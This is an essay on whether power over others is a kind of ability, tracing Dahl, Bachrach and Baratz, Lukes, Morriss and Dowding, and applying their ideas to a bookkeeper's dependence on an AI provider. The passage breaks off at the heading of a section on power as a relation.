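# Whether power over others is a kind of ability, and what follows for judging AI's influence on humans

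## Power over others and power to act, from Dahl to Lukes (1957–1974)

Political theorists usually distinguish two senses of "power" by preposition. *Power-to* is the ability of a person or group to bring about outcomes, whether or not those outcomes involve other people. A carpenter, for example, has the power to build a staircase. *Power-over* is the capacity of one party (the holder) to determine or constrain what another party (the subject) does, gets or wants. An employer who can dismiss the carpenter at will has power over the carpenter. Since the middle of the twentieth century, theorists have argued about how power-to and power-over relate, and above all about whether power-over is a kind of power-to.

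The argument now also applies to artificial intelligence. Suppose a bookkeeper who has always worked alone starts to use an AI assistant, which lets her draft contracts, read foreign tax rules and take on five times as many clients. After a year her business depends on it, and the company that provides the assistant can suspend her account, raise the price or change what the assistant will help with. Her power-to has grown, at least for as long as she has access, but the company also has a power over her that nobody had before. AI researchers discuss a similar problem for whole societies under the name of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

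A theorist who says that power-over "reduces to" power-to may be making either of two claims. The classificatory reduction is the claim that every case of power-over is also a case of power-to. For example, the provider can stop the bookkeeper's work, so stopping it is one of the provider's abilities. The evaluative reduction is the stronger claim that counting abilities captures everything that matters about power-over. The first claim can be true while the second is false. Similarly, every theft is a transfer of goods, but a list of who holds which goods before and after does not show that a theft took place.

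Theorists disagree about whether power over others (power-over) is a kind of power to act (power-to). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), some define power-over as the capacity to impose one's will on others, which makes it a derivative form of power-to. Others hold that the two terms name fundamentally different concepts and that theorists should not try to combine them in a single account. In the 1950s and 1960s, few political scientists had reason to take a side, because in their discipline "power" normally meant power-over.

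### Weber's definition and Dahl's measure

Much of the later debate started from the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of power in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922). Weber defined *Macht* (power) as the probability that one party to a social relationship is "in a position" to get its way even when others resist, whatever that probability rests on. He found this concept very broad, since any quality of a person and any combination of circumstances might put someone in such a position. He also defined a narrower concept, *Herrschaft*, as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has *Herrschaft* only if it can give them orders and expect them to obey. Haugaard, in *The Four Dimensions of Power* (2020), points out that *Macht* has a narrower and more coercive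 sense than the English word "power", and argues that Weber's definition tilted the later debate towards domination, meaning what the powerful do to the less powerful at their expense.

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl tried to define power in a way that political scientists could, in principle, measure. He imagined a man standing on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. They do, but nobody thinks he has any power over them, because they would have kept right anyway. When a police officer orders traffic that would normally go straight to turn off, and it does, the officer has changed what the drivers do. On Dahl's definition, A's power over B depends on how far A can get B to do things that B would not have done anyway. He added that A's action must come before B's response, and that there must be some connection between the two.

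To say only that the president has power over Congress is, on Dahl's view, not very informative. A fuller statement gives the base of the power (the resources the holder can draw on, such as patronage or a veto), the means of using it (a promise or a threat, say), its scope (which responses the holder can bring about) and its amount. Dahl expressed the amount as a difference between two probabilities:

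M = P(B does x, given that A does w) − P(B does x, given that A does not do w)

In Dahl's worked example, he wants a student, Jones, to read *The Great Transformation* over the holidays. If Dahl says nothing, the chance that Jones will read it is about 1 in 100. If Dahl politely asks, the chance is still 1 in 100, so M = 0.01 − 0.01 = 0, and polite requests give Dahl no power over Jones's holiday reading. If Dahl threatens to fail Jones in the course, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so M = 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The base of this power is a teacher's right to fail a student, and the means is the threat.

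M reaches its maximum of 1 when A always gets B to do what B would never do otherwise. It is 0 when B's conduct is statistically independent of A's, and it can also be negative. If a father's request that his son stay home and mow the lawn always makes the boy go swimming, when he would otherwise have stayed home, the father has what Dahl called negative power. A's intentions are not part of the calculation.

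Dahl's measure of power, M, is little help in adding up a person's total power. Dahl could, with near certainty, bring ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left for New York. The New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. Dahl thought no one could say who had more power unless they were prepared to treat the two relationships as comparable, because no valid scale combines how many people a holder affects, in which matters, and by how much. If different instances of power-over cannot be added into one total, it is hard to see how anyone could subtract that total from a person's gains in power-to.

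Applying the measure to real politics exposed a deeper difficulty. Dahl and two colleagues wanted to rank 34 United States senators by their influence on the Senate between 1946 and 1954. Let p1 be the probability that the Senate passes a bill when a given senator works for it, p2 the probability when the senator works against it, and p3 the probability when the senator does nothing. The senator's power in support is p1 − p3 and in opposition p3 − p2, and the two sum to p1 − p2. The do-nothing term cancels, which was convenient because the only systematic records were the final votes, and these do not show who had done nothing beforehand. The three researchers finally compared senators in pairs, using the same kind of difference.

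Dropping the baseline led to what Dahl called the problem of the chameleon. A senator might take no position in advance, work out which way the majority is going and vote with it. Every bill this senator supports passes and every bill this senator opposes fails, so p1 − p2 equals 1, the highest possible score, even though the senator has not changed a single vote. The figures therefore can no longer be used to distinguish the police officer from the man on the corner.

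### Keeping issues off the agenda

Dahl's best-known study of power, *Who Governs?* (1961), examined his own city, New Haven. He followed decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and recorded who got proposals adopted, who vetoed the proposals of others and whose proposals failed. Different people prevailed on different issues, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city, and he and his colleagues became known as pluralists for this view. He was answering two books from the 1950s. C. Wright Mills's *The Power Elite* had described the United States as ruled by a small group, and Floyd Hunter's *Community Power Structure* had described a large southern city in the same way. Dahl complained that neither Mills nor Hunter had examined a series of actual decisions to see whether the supposed elite regularly got its way against opposition.

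Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that studying decisions reveals only one face of power. A also has power over B when A helps to sustain values and procedural rules that keep certain issues from reaching a public decision. The more successfully A does this, the less evidence of it a study of decisions will find. Bachrach and Baratz borrowed the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's phrase "mobilization of bias" to describe how any form of political organisation admits some conflicts and excludes others.

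One of their examples came from Dahl's own material. New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee, worked with a body of prominent citizens known as the CAC. It neither initiated proposals nor vetoed the mayor's, and Dahl inferred that it had virtually no power. He also noted that Lee was particularly good at estimating what the CAC would support or reject. Bachrach and Baratz observed that the lack of vetoes fits the opposite conclusion equally well, since the CAC, or the interests it represented, may have been so powerful that Lee never proposed anything it would quarrel with. To decide between the two conclusions, we would need to know what Lee would have proposed in a city without such people.

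How much of this counts against Dahl's concept, rather than his way of studying New Haven, is open to dispute. In *The Faces of Power Revisited*, David Baldwin notes that Bachrach and Baratz never cite the 1957 article and attack only one of the six working measures of influence in *Who Governs?* Dahl's formula can handle some cases of agenda control. If x is "the council never debates the tax" and w is a quiet word from a banker to the council's chairman, M is high. The CAC fits less easily, because Dahl's article requires the holder to act before the subject responds, and on the reading that makes the CAC powerful, it did not have to act. Dahl later changed his definition on this point. Baldwin reports that in the 1976 edition of Dahl's textbook, influence runs from A's preferences to B's behaviour, which allows for a subject who guesses what the holder would dislike and avoids it.

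### Lukes and the shaping of wants

The political and social theorist Steven Lukes thought Bachrach and Baratz's account of power was incomplete. In his short 1974 book, *Power: A Radical View*, he called the pluralists' approach one-dimensional and Bachrach and Baratz's two-dimensional, and argued for a third dimension. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, reprinted the 1974 text almost unaltered.

Under pressure from pluralist critics, Bachrach and Baratz came to hold that an investigator must be able to find some conflict, open or covert. If the people shut out by the system have no grievances, the investigator has to presume that they agree with the way things are. Lukes answered that the absence of grievances may itself result from power. Those with power can make people act against their wishes, but they can also shape those wishes through control of information, the mass media and upbringing.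 People may then accept their place because they can imagine no alternative, or because they think it natural or ordained by God. Lukes considered this the supreme exercise of power, since it prevents conflict from arising. He also dropped the assumption that someone must have decided on this result, arguing that institutions and habits can keep people quiet for generations without any individual having chosen it.

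Lukes saw these as three views of a single concept, in which A exercises power over B by affecting B in a way that goes against B's interests. The views differ over what interests are. The pluralists look at the policy preferences that people reveal when they take part in politics. Bachrach and Baratz add the grievances of people whom the political system excludes. Lukes adds "real interests", meaning what people would want if they were able to make the choice.

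Dahl's allies had objected to this sort of claim before Lukes made it. Nelson Polsby argued that an analyst who assigns real interests to a class can accuse its members of false consciousness whenever they disagree with the analyst. He added that infinitely many things fail to happen in any city, and that outsiders have no right to decide which of these matter. Raymond Wolfinger argued that if a theory predicts that people in a certain position will rebel and they do not, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and the researcher cannot tell which.

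Lukes replied that someone may have exercised power even if this is difficult to show. He also pointed out that every attribution of power, Dahl's included, depends on a claim about what B would otherwise have done. When A and B openly want different things and A wins, a researcher can safely assume that B would otherwise have done what B wanted. Where there is no conflict, the researcher must find other grounds for the claim and identify the mechanism by which A produced the result. Lukes left it to B to identify B's real interests, by choosing under conditions of "relative autonomy" and independently of A's power. In Dahl's notation, a researcher needs a value for the second probability in M, the chance that B would have wanted x without A's influence, but nobody has observed B without that influence.

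Lukes's main evidence that this can be done was Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971). Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary had a strong party organisation and one dominant employer, US Steel. Crenson traced the delay to these differences. The comparison provides what Polsby and Wolfinger had asked for, since East Chicago shows roughly what Gary might have done under different conditions. But it is better evidence that an issue was suppressed than that people's wants were shaped, and Lukes himself placed the book on the border between the second and third dimensions. Baldwin also notes that Lukes had to assume cleaner air would not have led to job losses in order to say that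 Gary's silence went against its workers' interests. If jobs might have been lost, steelworkers could have had good reasons of their own to keep quiet about the smoke.

Lukes also identified a case that Dahl's measure gets wrong. Suppose that Dahl and Jones's father both threaten Jones over the unread book, that either threat would be enough, and that Jones reads it. With the other threat still in place, removing either one would not change what Jones does, so M is about 0 for both Dahl and the father, although Jones is plainly acting under pressure from both. Lukes called this an "operative" exercise of power, as distinct from an "effective" one, in which the holder's action changes the result.

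Lukes could not decide whether persuading someone with good reasons is a form of power. If A persuades B in this way, A has caused B to think something B would not otherwise have thought, which looks like power. But B accepted the reasons autonomously, so the reasons, rather than A, seem responsible for the change. Lukes said he saw no way of resolving this conflict.

### The case against power-to

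By 1974 two well-known theorists had defined power differently, and Lukes had to explain why he did not follow them. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons defined power as a society's general capacity to get its members to carry out binding obligations in the service of collective goals. He compared it to money. Just as a trusted bank can create credit, trusted leaders can achieve things that everyone wants and gains from. On this definition, one party's power need not be another's loss and, as Parsons accepted, a threat with no legitimacy behind it is not a use of power.

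The political philosopher Hannah Arendt defined power as "the human ability not just to act but to act in concert". In her view, power belongs to a group and lasts only while the group holds together. She considered violence its opposite and argued that a gun can produce instant obedience but never power. She therefore agreed with Montesquieu that tyranny is the most violent and least powerful form of government.

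Lukes granted that these definitions were rationally defensible but gave two reasons for preferring his own. The first was that they focus on "power to" and neglect "power over", so power becomes a capacity, facility or ability instead of a relationship. He argued that this obscures the fact that some people exercise power over others. It also obscures the reason for studying power, which is to understand how some people secure the compliance of others by overcoming or averting their opposition. Lukes drew on Giddens, who had argued in *'Power' in the Recent Writings of Talcott Parsons* (1968) that Parsons's account was at least as partisan as the coercion theory it was meant to replace. Authoritative decisions very often serve sectional interests, and Parsons's definition excluded that fact from the study of power.

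Lukes's other reason was that his own terms let him say whatever Parsons and Arendt wanted to say about cooperation, by calling it "influence" where there is no conflict of interests, but their terms did not let him say what he wanted to say about domination.

This second argument is weaker than it looks, because Lukes's own definition also excludes some cases from power, namely those in which a holder gets a subject to act in the subject's real interests. On the 1974 definition, a parent who makes a child wear a seat belt has no lasting claim to be exercising power over the child. Baldwin reports that Dahl later made the corresponding point about interests, which is that people can define power and interests independently and still say everything they wanted to say about how the two connect. Lukes dropped the requirement of harm in 2005.

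The objection that power-to definitions hide conflict is sound against Parsons and Arendt, but it doesn't refute the classificatory reduction, because neither of them claimed that power over others is one ability among many. Parsons admitted power over others only in its legitimate form, and Arendt separated command and obedience from power altogether. A theorist who lists the ability to coerce among a person's abilities has not hidden it. Lukes's argument is stronger against the evaluative reduction, since he was saying that people who ask about power want to know how one party stands in relation to another, and that talk of capacities draws attention away from this. In 1974 he asserted the point more than he argued for it, since he had no opponent who acknowledged power over others and still called it an ability.

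The tradition he dismissed also has some merit. Haugaard argues that domination usually depends on the abilities it gives to the dominated. Exploited workers may keep working without visible resistance partly because they want the wage and group membership that the job brings. Similarly, the provider has power over the bookkeeper because the assistant is useful to her, and that power alone does not explain why she stays.

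According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even Dahl's sharpest critics in the debate over American cities kept his picture of power as something that one party exercises over another. Some definitions, though, described power as a capacity. Weber had written of being "in a position" to prevail, and Dahl's first formula concerns what A *can* get B to do. A few pages later, Dahl writes of a successful attempt. Lukes noticed this shift from having power to using it in 1974. Dahl's measure M also compares two hypothetical situations, so it could be high for a threat that nobody ever makes. In their research, however, the pluralists counted successes and defeats. Bachrach and Baratz came to treat even nondecisions as a kind of decision, and Lukes defined when one party *exercises* power over another. Mills, by contrast, had written in 1956 that whether the powerful make decisions matters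 less than the fact that they occupy the positions from which decisions come.

The difference matters in practice for the bookkeeper. Suppose her provider has never suspended her account, refused her a task or considered doing either, and she has never worried that it might. If power exists only when it is exercised, the provider has no power over her until it interferes.

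## Power as ability in Pitkin, Morriss and Dowding (1972–2005)

Several theorists treated power as an ability. People keep their abilities when they are not using them, so on this view unused power is still power. The American political theorist Hanna Pitkin made an early case for this view in *Wittgenstein and Justice* (1972). She pointed out that the English word "power" is related to the French *pouvoir* and the Latin *potere*, which mean "to be able". She concluded that power is "capacity, potential, ability, or wherewithal" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

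The history of a word is weak evidence of what people now mean by it. It also gives no reason to treat power-to and power-over differently, since both terms contain the same noun. Pitkin nevertheless thought that they name different concepts. She argued that a person can have the power to do something alone, but power over someone always involves another person. This difference is real, but power-over could still be a kind of power-to. Being an uncle requires a niece or nephew and being a man does not, yet every uncle is a man. In the later debate, the encyclopedia lists Pitkin among opponents of combining the two concepts, while Parietti's *On the Concept of Power* (2015) cites her as a forerunner of the view that power-over depends on power-to.

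Parietti reaches that view with a shorter argument. In English, "can" means "has the power to". Dahl defines power-over by what A *can* get B to do. If we replace "can" with "has the power to", we see that Dahl defined power-over in terms of power-to.

Parietti also thinks this equivalence is a problem for anyone who defines power as ability, because nobody can explain what an ability is without using "can" or "power" again. He is right that "ability" is closer to a synonym for "power" than to a definition of it. But the classificatory reduction does not need a definition of ability, just as a child can know that every spaniel is a dog without being able to define "dog".

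### Morriss's two fallacies

The political theorist Peter Morriss developed the ability account in detail in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), reissued in 2002 with a long new introduction. For Morriss, power is a disposition, a property that something can have without displaying it. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits in the cupboard, because it would break if someone dropped it. A pianist doesn't lose the ability to play when she gets up from the piano. Dispositions hold only under certain conditions, which people often leave unstated. The political scientist Keith Dowding (2008), in *Power, Capability and Ableness*, notes that a scientist would define fragility relative to temperature, while in ordinary life we assume the temperatures at which we handle things.

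Morriss used the term "exercise fallacy" for the mistake of equating power with its use, which is an event, unlike having power. The pluralists who counted whose proposals succeeded in New Haven had a record of events. That record is evidence that someone had power, but it would leave out a person who had power and never needed to use it. On this view, the bookkeeper's provider already has power over her, even if it never interferes. Lukes, who in 1974 had defined what it is to *exercise* power, accepted the point in 2005. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as calling power "a potentiality, not an actuality".

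The "vehicle fallacy" is the mistake of equating power with the resources that provide it. The philosopher Anthony Kenny had used the example of whisky, in which alcohol is the vehicle of the power to intoxicate but is not that power itself. In politics, the vehicles include wealth, votes and public office. Morriss argued that researchers cannot measure power simply by adding these up, because a resource's worth depends on how other people react to it. For example, pluralists and their opponents agreed that Western societies distribute votes fairly evenly and wealth very unevenly. They disagreed about how much people can achieve with votes, and counting votes and dollars will not settle that question.

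Dowding replied that there is no fallacy if researchers measure resources relationally. The power that money gives someone depends on how much money other people have. At an auction, a bidder with $1,000 can buy a painting if the other bidders have $500 each, but not if one of them has $2,000 and wants the painting badly. Researchers can then use resources as a measure, but Dowding in effect concedes much of Morriss's point, because they have to know what the other bidders own and want.

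### Effecting, affecting and ableness

Lukes wrote in 1974 that the common core of all talk of power is the notion that A in some way affects B. Morriss replied that power is about *effecting*, which means bringing something about, rather than affecting, which means altering something in any way. Fair Start Movement's *What is Power?* (2023), a set of reading notes that quotes Morriss's book at length, gives the counterexamples Morriss collected from earlier writers. A man who carelessly displays a full wallet affects the thief who then robs him. A driver who overturns a car affects the insurance company that pays for it, and a financier who goes bankrupt affects thousands of investors. None of them thereby exercises power over those they affect.

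Dahl's measure, M, gives the wrong answer in the wallet case. The thief is much more likely to rob the man after seeing his wallet, so M is high and the victim seems to have power over the thief. Morriss would say that the victim affected the thief without effecting anything. An undercover police officer who displayed the same wallet to draw the thief into a trap would be bringing about an outcome, and would have some power over the thief.

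Morriss borrowed another example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which someone owns a machine that makes rain fall within six hours when she presses a button. Does she have the power to make rain on a day when it would have rained later anyway? Morriss thought the answer depends on why we are asking. Gardeners want their plants watered and do not care whether the machine or the weather does it. They care about the ability to *ensure* rain, which the owner has on any clear day. On Dahl's measure, she would have no power on days when rain is already coming, because pressing the button makes no difference to whether it rains.

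The same reasoning applies to Lukes's case in which Jones's teacher and father each threaten him over an unread book, and M is about 0 for both. Each can ensure that Jones reads the book, whatever the other does, so on the ability account each has power over him. The account also gives the right result for Dahl's man on the street corner, who commands drivers to keep right. His commands would not have stopped the drivers if they had wanted to keep left, so he has no power over them.

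Morriss also distinguished ability, which is what someone could do given the opportunity, from what he called *ableness*, which is what they can do in their present circumstances. A pianist on a ship without a piano has the ability to play but not the ableness. Two pilots can both have the ability to fly a plane, but if there is only one plane with one set of controls, they cannot both have the ableness at once. Laws, prices and other people's decisions can change a person's ableness without changing her skills. Most of what the bookkeeper gained from her AI assistant is ableness. If the provider suspends her account, she will still know as much about bookkeeping but will no longer be able to serve five times as many clients.

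### Why people ask about power

Morriss thought that a theory of power should start from why people want the concept. He identified three contexts in which they use it. In practical contexts, people want to know what others can do, so that they can get help from them or avoid being harmed. In Hayward and Lukes (2012), *Nobody to Shoot?*, Lukes recalls Brian Barry's remark that the CIA needs to know whom to bribe. In moral contexts, people want to know whom to hold responsible. A lifeguard who stays in the chair while a swimmer drowns has an excuse only if he could not have reached the swimmer. In evaluative contexts, people judge whole societies by how far citizens can meet their own needs and how far they are free from the power of others.

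Lukes praises Morriss for asking the question but thinks his moral context needs a political one alongside it. When poor and racially oppressed residents of American cities cannot find decent housing, landlords who discriminate may bear some of the blame. But there may also be officials who could make a difference, even though they break no law and take only routine decisions. Lukes wants to identify these officials to hold them to account for the past and to change what happens next. This fits the ability account well, because the officials are answerable for what they *could* do. But a list of abilities does not by itself show who is responsible. A billionaire in another country could also afford to house the tenants, and most people would not say she is responsible for their situation.

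Morriss claimed that in all three contexts it is more natural and more informative to ask what people have power to do than whom they have power over. This claim is hardest to defend in the evaluative context, where he conceded that the idea of power-over is useful. He argued that we care about power-over only because we care whether oppressed people can do what they want. In a passage that Fair Start Movement quotes, he wrote that if a man called Abel cannot get out of a locked room, it will not matter to Abel whether someone locked him in deliberately or by accident, or the wind blew the door shut. This is an argument for the evaluative reduction, the claim that counting abilities captures everything that matters about power-over.

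Abel might disagree, because a jailer who locked the door on purpose, unlike the wind, might lock it again tomorrow or demand money for opening it. Abel's present abilities are the same in both cases, so Morriss can register the difference only by listing the jailer's abilities as well. The cause also matters for Morriss's moral purpose, because only the jailer can be blamed.

### The reduction in steps

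The ability theorists' argument for the classificatory reduction is short enough to set out in full:

1. Power over B is the ability to get B to do things.
2. What B does is an outcome.
3. So power over B is the ability to bring about outcomes of a certain kind, namely B's conduct.
4. Power-to is the ability to bring about outcomes of any kind.
5. So power over B is a species of power-to.

The argument is valid. Step 4 only states what "power-to" means, and denying step 2 would be odd, since what people do is among the things that can happen. A critic therefore has to deny step 1.

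One way to do that is to find a case in which A has power over B but cannot get B to do anything. A singer whose fans copy her clothes might seem to have power over them even if she could not get them to wear anything in particular. Morriss would say that she has influence rather than power, because she affects her fans without being able to effect anything through them, so the dispute is partly about whether to call such cases power. The ability theorist can also make such cases harder to find by reading "do things" broadly, to include refraining from something, going without it or coming to want it.

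The other way is to accept that anyone with power over B can get B to do things, but to deny that power over B *is* this ability. An employer can get the carpenter to work late because of the relation between them, and a critic might say that the power consists in this relation and that the ability results from it. This view is compatible with the classificatory reduction as a claim about cases, since every case of power-over would still involve a power-to. But it challenges the evaluative reduction, because the relation may matter for reasons unrelated to the particular things A can get B to do.

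The political theorist Felix Oppenheim argued in the same vein that talk of power *to* do things cannot show what is distinctive about social power, which is that it connects one person's action with another's. Morriss replied that anyone interested in conflict can look at people's power to win conflicts, or to "kick others around". He thought the idea of a capacity to effect outcomes could express everything that needs saying about power. This answers Lukes's 1974 complaint that conflict "disappears" when theorists define power as a capacity. It is a weaker reply to Oppenheim, since being able to *describe* a relation in terms of abilities does not show that only the abilities matter. According to Parietti, Morriss himself retreated somewhat from the priority of power-to in the introduction to the 2002 edition.

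The conclusion also does not imply that every power-to is a power-over. The carpenter's power to build a staircase, for example, is not a power over anyone. Arash Abizadeh observes in *The Grammar of Social Power* that theorists in the opposing tradition often hold that all *relevant* social power is power-over. They can therefore accept that the carpenter has an ability but deny that students of politics should study it.

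### Dowding's outcome power and social power

Dowding built his version of the ability account on rational choice theory, which models people as choosing the available option that best satisfies their preferences. Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote his two main definitions in *Power and Luck*. Outcome power is "the ability of an actor to bring about or help bring about outcomes". Social power is the ability "deliberately to change the incentive structure of another actor or actors" in order to bring about or help bring about outcomes.

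Social power is a kind of outcome power because it is the ability to bring about outcomes by a particular means, changing other people's incentives. Suppose a landlord wants a flat painted. If he can paint it himself, he has outcome power. If he can get the tenant to paint it by offering a month's free rent, he has social power, because he can change what the tenant stands to gain. In both cases, he can bring about the same outcome, a painted flat. Threats also change incentives, as does information that alters what someone expects to gain or lose.

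Social power is narrower than power-over as most people understand it. If a newspaper owner makes readers want a war, the owner has changed their preferences rather than the incentives they face. Lukes and Haglund object that Dowding's definition leaves out this kind of case. They also object to the word "deliberately", since investors can put people out of work without knowing they exist. But neither objection counts against the reduction. Making readers want a war and closing a factory are both outcomes someone can bring about, so they fall under outcome power even if they do not count as social power.

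### Luck and decisiveness

Dowding's best-known and most disputed idea concerns people who get what they want without doing anything. It came from an article by the political philosopher Brian Barry called "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" (1980). Barry pointed out that how often people get what they want depends only partly on their power, because some of it would have happened anyway. Lukes and Haglund give his definitions. *Luck* is the probability of getting what you want without trying. *Decisiveness* is the increase in that probability if you try. A person's overall rate of success, when they do try, is therefore the sum of the two:

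success = luck + decisiveness

Suppose a committee has three members and a motion needs at least two votes to pass. Ana wants the motion to pass. If she does not try, meaning she abstains, it will pass only if both colleagues vote for it. If she votes for it, it will pass as long as at least one colleague does too. Let p be the probability that each colleague votes in favour, independently of the other. Ana's luck is then p², and her decisiveness is 2p(1 − p), the probability that her colleagues split. If the rules gave Ana two votes, she could pass the motion alone, so her success would be 1 and her decisiveness 1 − p².

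| Probability that each colleague votes in favour | Luck | Decisiveness with one vote | Success with one vote | Decisiveness with two votes | Success with two votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

With one vote, Ana succeeds 99% of the time when her colleagues tend to agree with her and 19% of the time when they tend to disagree. Her decisiveness is 0.18 in both cases, so the whole difference is luck. A second vote would raise her success rate from 99% to 100% among friendly colleagues and from 19% to 100% among hostile ones. Anyone who looked only at how often Ana got her way on a friendly committee would conclude that one vote is nearly as good as two.

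Barry held that a person has more power the more opposition they can overcome, that is, the wider the range of unfavourable preferences within which they are decisive. He did not equate power with decisiveness itself, because decisiveness changes whenever other people change their minds. Ana's two colleagues, for example, can vote in four ways. With one vote, she is decisive in the two cases where they split. With two votes, she is also decisive when both vote against her. This is true whatever her colleagues think of the motion.

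Barry's distinction also explains why Dahl and his colleagues could not detect the chameleon, the senator who always joins the majority. They dropped the baseline probability that a bill passes when a senator does nothing, which is the senator's luck on that bill. The chameleon's bills would have passed anyway, so the chameleon has a luck of 1 and a decisiveness of 0.

According to Fair Start Movement, Barry held that power is necessarily connected with resistance, and therefore that ableness, however important, is not a form of power. Morriss thought it strange to say that a powerful person becomes powerless when nobody chooses to resist. Barry had accepted that a person's ableness grows as actual resistance falls. Morriss's reply counts against the claim that power requires *actual* resistance, but not against the view Lukes and Haglund attribute to Barry, that power is the ability to overcome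 resistance that may or may not occur. On that view, Ana's second vote gives her more power even on a committee where everyone agrees.

Dowding revised Barry's definition, defining power as the probability of getting what you want if you act, across all the possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in other people's preferences. If we give equal weight to the four ways Ana's colleagues could vote, her power is 3/4 with one vote and 1 with two. Barry counts only the cases in which she is decisive, which gives 2/4 and 3/4. Dowding also counts the case in which both colleagues vote in favour and the motion would have passed without her, because she would still get what she wants if she acted. Morriss's gardener similarly counts a day on which it would have rained anyway.

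### Systematic luck

Dowding argued that some people regularly get what they want without having to act, "because of the way society is structured". He called this systematic luck. For example, Ana's colleagues might agree with her 90% of the time because all three of them own property in the same district. Dowding admitted that calling luck systematic may seem odd, and said he meant something closer to fortune than to chance.

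Dowding's main example was the position of capitalists in a democracy. Governments that want to win the next election need a healthy economy in the short run, so they have reason to avoid measures that would disrupt business. Capitalists therefore get much of what they want without asking. Dowding allowed that politicians may also hold back because they fear that business will intervene. He thought the difference between luck and power here was empirical, and that it shows when someone challenges the capitalists' interests. They are powerful if they can respond and only lucky if they can't, though many groups are both lucky and powerful.

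Dowding used systematic luck to reinterpret the case of Gary, Indiana, where Lukes had attributed the city's long failure to control its air pollution to US Steel's power. Everyone in a city benefits from clean air, including those who did nothing to get it, so each resident has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose cleaner air would be worth $500 to a resident, and her own campaigning would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the difference. Her expected benefit from campaigning is then 5 cents, which is not worth giving up an evening for. Economists call this a collective action problem. It can keep a large group from getting what nearly all its members want even if nobody opposes them.

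On this interpretation, US Steel was systematically lucky that the residents of Gary found it hard to organise. Dowding attributed East Chicago's earlier action to local accidents, including an unusually capable official in the public attorney's office who could have earned more in the private sector. He called it the "blame fallacy" to assume that if some people are powerless, powerful people must be stopping them from getting what they want.

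### Whether "luck" hides power

Lukes and Haglund object that what Dowding calls luck is power. Capitalists constrain politicians without having to try to influence anyone, simply by carrying on their normal business, because a government's chances of re-election depend on whether capitalists invest. How much capitalists benefit also differs between countries. Lukes and Haglund compare the Scandinavian countries, which have social democratic histories, with others that distribute income and welfare differently, and conclude that the distribution of power is a political choice. They argue that calling those who gain from it lucky treats that distribution as fate rather than as a political matter.

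Lukes and Haglund make a similar point about collective action problems. American workers find it difficult to form unions partly because the law gives them little protection against being fired. In the American South, racist attitudes kept white strikers from joining black workers against mining companies. Other people's power may therefore help explain why a group cannot organise, even if nobody is currently doing anything to stop it. Lukes and Haglund also reject the idea that power always involves a positive action. They write that the United States showed its power by *not* ratifying the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

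Their last complaint is that luck explains nothing, because saying that people are rich through luck or fate doesn't explain why they are rich.

Dowding answers this complaint in the notes to *Power, Capability and Ableness*. He says that luck is not a device for rescuing an explanation, because a researcher can analyse it as the degree to which actors' preferences converge or diverge. Other features of a society's structure can then help to explain why they converge. So when Dowding says that capitalists are systematically lucky, he is describing a pattern that needs explaining. In an interview with New Philosopher, he also said that he has no single definition of power, and that a definition adopted for one analysis need not hold everywhere and always.

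This is a good answer to the charge that luck explains nothing, but it is less satisfactory on where preferences come from. Lukes and Haglund cite John Gaventa's study of an Appalachian mining valley, where miners struggled openly against the mine owners but eventually acquiesced. A researcher who arrived at the end might find no opposition and conclude that the owners were lucky. Someone who had followed the valley for decades would see that the owners had earlier defeated the opposition. The conclusion depends on how far back the researcher looks, and Dowding's definitions include no rule for this.

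The distinction between luck and social power also makes a person's power depend on what others already know, which seems strange. Suppose a factory owner would move her business abroad if the council raised a local tax. If the council already knows this and leaves the tax alone, she gets what she wants without acting, which counts as luck. If the council does not know and she tells it, she deliberately changes its incentives, which counts as social power.

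The best solution is to keep to Dowding's claim that power is a disposition. The owner was able to inform the council all along, so she had power in both cases, though she used it in only one. "Luck" then describes how she got the result on a particular occasion, and she can be both lucky and powerful. This fits Dowding's own test, which is whether capitalists *could* respond to a challenge. The same applies to New Haven's committee of prominent citizens, the CAC, which never vetoed the mayor's proposals. Its members may have been lucky that the mayor wanted what they wanted, but whether they had power depends on what they could have done if he had not.

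Understood in this way, Lukes and Haglund's objection is mainly a reason to widen Dowding's idea of social power and to be careful about inferring from someone's luck that they lack power. It does not show that power over others is something other than an ability. Lukes and Haglund themselves write that the power of the powerful consists in their "being capable of and responsible for" affecting other people's interests. Being capable is a matter of ability. They add responsibility, which they think nobody can assign without making moral and political judgements.

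### What the ability account gains

Treating power as ability allows some comparisons that are hard to make from a record of wins and losses. Ana has more power with two votes than with one, even if she is never outvoted either way. Morriss contrasted the British prime minister's power to dissolve Parliament with the American president's lack of such power over Congress. These comparisons work because each concerns power over the same outcome. The account does not solve Dahl's problem of comparing power over different things, such as students' attendance at an examination and drivers' parking habits. Lukes and Haglund argue that such comparisons depend on which outcomes are more significant, which people cannot settle without value judgements.

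The view also covers power that nobody has used. A company that could suspend the bookkeeper's account has that ability even if it has never suspended anyone's. Without waiting for the company to interfere, a researcher could look for evidence of the ability in the contract, the company's technical controls and how easily the bookkeeper could switch to another provider.

Finally, an ability theorist can say that someone has power without finding a conflict. A parent who can make a child wear a seat belt has power over the child, even though wearing it is in the child's interests. Likewise, the company may want the bookkeeper's business to do well, and she may be entirely happy with its service, but it can still stop her work while she cannot stop the company's.

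## Power as a relation in Wartenberg, Lukes and Haugaard (1990–2012)

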